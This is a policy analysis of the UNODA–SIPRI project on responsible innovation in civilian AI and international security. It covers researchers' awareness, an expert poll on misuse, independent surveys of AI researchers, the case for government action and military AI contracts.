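The project's staff promoted their work to diplomats and the AI industry. At the UN side event in October 2024, Meserole said companies were ready to adopt responsible practices. In July 2025, Ovink, Palayer and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network spoke to more than 200 people at the AI for Good Summit in Geneva, according to UNODA. They argued that change had to start with educating AI practitioners.

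It is much harder to find evidence that teachers use the materials. Neither UNODA nor SIPRI appears to have named a university that has added the handbook or slides to a course, or published download or podcast listener figures. Righetti and Boulanin recommend the materials to robotics teachers, but both were involved in the project, so their recommendation is not independent evidence of use.

Ovink acknowledged in the closing blog post that responsible innovation practices were not yet part of standard science and engineering courses. The handbook was new then, and universities often take more than a year to change a degree. A lecturer could also use the slides in a single class without telling UNODA. Language may be another obstacle, since UNODA's catalogue lists the handbook only in English, although the project recruited students from around the world.

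## What did the project find about researchers' awareness, and who does it say should act?

Boulanin and colleagues concluded in the project's final report that people who work on civilian AI had become more aware of security risks, but that practice varied widely and large companies were far better equipped than everyone else. They also concluded that researchers and companies would not deal with these risks well enough on their own, so governments had to intervene. They drew on published documents and on what people told them at meetings and workshops, but did not survey the project's more than 200 expert contributors.

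### How awareness changed

Boulanin and colleagues think AI companies and researchers began to connect "responsible AI" to international security only between about 2020 and 2025, though they had talked about responsible AI for more than ten years. Generative AI spread quickly, many researchers studied how people could misuse it, and prominent scientists signed open letters about global risks. Analysts feared that AI would disrupt the many elections held in 2024. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the change of government in the United States also affected how parts of the industry saw military uses of their products.

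The clearest evidence of change is the safety frameworks that companies have published. Boulanin and colleagues list 12 companies that have issued one, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Naver and G42. Each framework sets out the risks a company sees in its models and how it responds. All of them treat misuse as a priority, whether for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons.

Companies look for these risks mainly with benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that measure, for example, how much a model knows about making biological weapons. In red-teaming, experts or other AI systems act as attackers. Neither method catches every risk. OpenAI's early tests focused on malware and misleading political content, but after releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, the company found people using them for medical spam and racist role-play.

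Greater attention to security did not always lead to more restraint, because a company can understand exactly how an army would use its model and still decide to sell it. In the same period, OpenAI, Google and Meta lost their reluctance to take military contracts, which Boulanin and colleagues describe as part of the same shift.

### Where the gaps are

Small and medium-sized firms commonly told the project that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. These firms make up the largest part of the European AI industry, and most have few or no staff to look for misuse. At an online roundtable, their representatives asked for checklists, self-assessments and basic customer-screening methods that a firm without a compliance team could use.

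Students and small firms often lacked the vocabulary to explain how their work related to peace and security. Many doctoral students said it took a lot of imagination to see how their research could cause harm. This is understandable for theoretical work, but less so for an algorithm that controls a swarm of drones, because armed forces could download the code as soon as it was posted. Large universities often have boards that can review such cases, but researchers usually have to approach the board themselves, and junior ones reportedly often don't. Universities also reward researchers for publishing, but not for being careful about what they publish.

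Few universities teach responsible innovation to technical students. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as exceptions. Three of the four helped with the project's workshops, so the list may partly reflect the project's contacts. Supporting materials from civil society rarely mention peace and security except in connection with risks such as chemical or nuclear weapons, and most are in English, as is the project's handbook.

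Large companies have the money to do better, but their efforts have been inconsistent. The success of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to release their own models sooner, and many safety staff left OpenAI over disagreements about how carefully it was testing. Companies also publish few technical details about their tests. At a closed-door meeting, several representatives said such details could help attackers get around safeguards. They preferred to share the details with each other and with government agencies, so everyone else has to rely on the companies' summaries.

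### The expert poll

Boulanin and colleagues also polled invited experts from government, universities, civil society and industry. The experts rated their concern about three kinds of AI misuse from 0 to 5. They then said whether generative AI mainly expanded existing threats in each area, changed their typical character (for example, by making attacks harder to trace), or was "game-changing", meaning that it introduced new threats.

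| Area | Rated their concern 5 out of 5 | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|
| Political misuse, such as deception or surveillance | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks (the digital domain) | 9 of 15 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

The totals vary, presumably because some experts skipped questions. Nine of the 14 experts rated their concern about physical attacks at 4, so counting only the top scores understates how worried they were. The average for physical attacks was about 3.7, compared with 4.4 for cyberattacks and 4.9 for political misuse.

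The experts were almost unanimous about political misuse, yet nearly half did not think generative AI had created new threats in that domain. These views are consistent because an old threat such as propaganda can become much worse when it becomes cheap to produce. Boulanin and colleagues say the experts saw the most transformative effect in the digital domain, but it led the political domain by only one vote, so the difference means little.

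The poll measures the concern of specialists who had accepted an invitation to discuss these risks, so it does not show how aware ordinary researchers are. Boulanin and colleagues do not date the poll, but it may have taken place at the project's September 2023 dialogue. UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023) reports that the 15 experts there discussed physical, digital and political misuse. If so, the poll was two years old when the final report came out.

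The discussion of the results was perhaps more useful than the numbers. AI experts tended to emphasise what was new about the technology, while specialists in a particular threat compared it with earlier technologies and were less impressed. Boulanin and colleagues see the same pattern in writing on biological weapons, where AI researchers worry that models will make the necessary knowledge easier to get, and biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs money, practical ability and a motive.

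### How strong is the evidence on awareness?

Boulanin and colleagues call their evidence about students and small firms anecdotal. The European External Action Service had planned surveys before and after the activities, which should have produced better evidence, but neither UNODA nor SIPRI appears to have published any results, and the final report contains none. Even a short questionnaire could have shown how many students could describe a misuse risk on arrival and how many could two days later.

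The organisers had also selected motivated students. If even they lacked the vocabulary, the average student may know less. The selection therefore makes the gap more believable, but it doesn't help anyone measure the gap or tell whether it has narrowed.

In July 2025, UNODA wrote that many people in civilian AI "don't realize" their work could have serious consequences for peace and security. Four months later, Boulanin and colleagues reported "clear evidence" that awareness and engagement had increased. Awareness could have risen and still be low, but neither UNODA nor SIPRI has published a baseline for measuring the change.

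At the UN side event in October 2024, Kerstin Vignard said many researchers were unaware that people in governance wanted to cooperate with them. A researcher could understand the risks well and still not know whom to contact.

### What independent surveys found

Many AI researchers worry about harmful uses of the technology. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and included a question about respondents' biggest worry about AI.

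The most common answer, at 10.6%, was malicious use, meaning intentional harm by criminals or members of the public. Another 9.9% named misuse, which here meant incorrect or inappropriate use, a broader definition than the project's. Misinformation came next at 8.8%. Only 0.2% named geopolitics, the category for AI driving international competition or conflict.

These results suggest that researchers know people can abuse AI but seldom connect this with conflict between states. The 0.2% figure probably understates their concern about war, because the question asked for a single worry. At least one answer that the team classed as malicious use also mentioned armed forces.

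Two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education. But O'Donovan and colleagues saw some signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. It is easy to agree with a general statement about responsibility, and the survey did not test whether anyone had delayed a paper or withheld code out of a sense of responsibility.

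Only 7.6% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. The questionnaire was in English, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are less informative about companies. They also cannot be used to determine whether the UNODA–SIPRI project had any effect.

A much smaller survey gives a better idea of how researchers talk about dual use. For *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, Van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed a mailing list of 400 to 500 specialists in computer-generated text and received 23 replies. Respondents mentioned disinformation, impersonation, scams and manipulative persuasion, along with wider problems such as energy use. His summary of the harms they named does not include military use.

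Two respondents saw little point in the question. One called it "ridiculous" and compared language technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink, which anyone creative enough could use to do harm. Van Miltenburg replied that academics have a privileged position and should consider how their actions influence society. The respondent's attitude may be harder to change than ignorance, because the respondent has thought about misuse and concluded that it is not useful for researchers to discuss.

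Many AI specialists already had views on military work before the project began. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in 2021, found that machine learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to logistics. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that 38% of AI professionals felt positive about working on projects funded by the US Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

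### Why the final report wants governments to act

Boulanin and colleagues note that most experts accept that people will misuse AI but disagree about how bad the results will be. For accidents and wider social effects, experts also disagree about how likely the harm is. Boulanin and colleagues don't think anyone needs to settle these disagreements first, because they expect responsible innovation to help with most of the risks anyway.

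They add that work on one risk need not come at the expense of another. That is too optimistic for the small firms they consulted, which said they struggled to carry out full risk assessments. A company with one engineer available for safety work has to choose whether to check for privacy problems, bias or weapons risks.

The more important part of the argument is that restraint is a collective action problem. Everyone would benefit from careful development, but each company has reasons to be less careful. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each could spend three more months testing for misuse. Both might prefer that everyone test. But if only one waits, it loses customers to its rival, and the public gets a poorly tested model anyway. So each has a reason to release early, even if its staff understand the risks.

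Education alone cannot solve this problem, because ignorance isn't the cause. A minimum standard could help by keeping careful companies from losing business to careless ones. It would have to cover companies in different countries, so Boulanin and colleagues want governments to coordinate.

In closed-door roundtables in spring 2025, representatives of major AI companies favoured light national regulation and doubted that a UN-led process could adapt quickly enough. Civil society groups and academics were more likely to want binding rules with enforcement. AI practitioners from countries that develop little AI were more positive about international rules, partly because many saw no other way to correct harms that fall mostly on the Global South.

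Boulanin and colleagues also say that methods for testing models are still immature, and that this was reportedly one reason why the EU made its code of practice for general-purpose AI voluntary. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. A government would find it hard to require a reliable test for biological weapons risk if nobody agreed on what the test should be. It could more easily require companies to disclose what they had tested and give outside evaluators access.

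### What it recommends

Boulanin and colleagues say senior academics should set an example and discuss possible misuse in ordinary technical classes. Academics could also use peer review and prizes to encourage careful work, and university leaders could make it count towards promotion. The promotion proposal is probably the most useful, because it would reward researchers for being careful. Lectures on responsible publishing are likely to have less effect while the career system rewards speed.

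AI companies should reveal more about how they assess risks and let vetted outsiders test models with the safety restrictions turned off. Small firms should use free checklists or get outside help. Industry bodies could adapt advice for these firms and draw lessons from fields where safety has long been critical.

States should encourage universities to teach responsible innovation, provide independent testing facilities and help companies, especially small ones. International organisations should coordinate their work, pool testing resources for countries that have none and help states understand the risks. Boulanin and colleagues want the UN's new scientific panel on AI to keep peace and security permanently on its agenda. They also suggest that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinate work on testing methods.

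These proposals are weaker than the argument for them requires. If competition makes companies careless, they need rules that bind their competitors as well. But Boulanin and colleagues do not recommend that states make risk assessment compulsory. They may have thought that stronger proposals had little chance, since they describe how relations between governments were worsening and how the US administration wanted fewer barriers to AI innovation. One advantage of their proposals is that governments can start on them without an international agreement.

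### Can researchers prevent harmful use?

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) accept that individual researchers rarely make political decisions about war, but argue that they have some power, especially when they act together. Their main example is Google's Project Maven, a US military contract to develop computer vision for drones. In 2018, workers pressed Google not to renew the contract, which slowed but did not end the company's move towards military work. Google and Amazon later signed cloud contracts with the Israeli government and military.

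Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia openly oppose military collaboration and recommend strikes and whistleblowing as well as discussion. This goes well beyond the UNODA–SIPRI handbook, which teaches people to assess their own projects. The two writers also acknowledge that a tenured professor can turn down military money more easily than a doctoral student, and that foreign students may take greater risks by protesting. Boulanin and colleagues make the more modest claim that responsible innovation can reduce the likelihood or scale of harm, which researchers can do without controlling every later use.

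Another objection is that responsible innovation can turn political questions into technical ones. Michiel van Oudheusden raised this in a 2014 paper, *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, arguing that such frameworks encourage people to deliberate but give too little attention to power. Boulanin and colleagues cite the paper when explaining what responsible innovation involves, but do not discuss its criticism.

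They report that after Russia invaded Ukraine, several European countries became less worried about armies adapting civilian technology, because Ukraine was defending itself that way. Germany began to reconsider the clauses that keep some of its universities out of military research. The European Commission proposed opening its next research programme, due to start in 2028, to dual-use projects. A drone researcher could have done the same risk assessment before and after the invasion and reached opposite conclusions, depending on which army seemed likely to benefit. An assessment can make that political choice visible, and people with different views can challenge it, but it cannot establish who is right.

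The project's focus on misuse also leaves out much of what governments deliberately do with AI. The 2022 project document refers repeatedly to "irresponsible actors", including malicious non-state groups. But the US Department of Defense awarded AI contracts of up to $200 million to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Euronews (2026) reported that a proposed boycott of ChatGPT surged in popularity after OpenAI signed another deal on military use in February 2026. The companies agreed to these uses, so the project's definition of misuse does not cover them.

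Military funding also reaches university research that looks civilian. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite a study of US Department of Defense grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" shielded scientists from moral concerns while still drawing them into military goals. In some calls, the department asked for long-term relationships or for students to be trained for defence work. A student doing such research needs to ask who is paying for it and why, as well as who might steal or misuse it.

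The project left military AI to existing diplomatic talks, but that division is harder to maintain now that the same companies sell models to the public and to armed forces.

A newer UN initiative, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, deals directly with military AI. Its voluntary guidelines cover companies' work from design and testing to support after delivery. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched it with the UN human rights office at a 2026 summit on military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). The guidelines are still in development, and Microsoft is among the contributors. Contributing does not commit a company to anything, so a less careful competitor could still take a contract that another firm turns down on principle.
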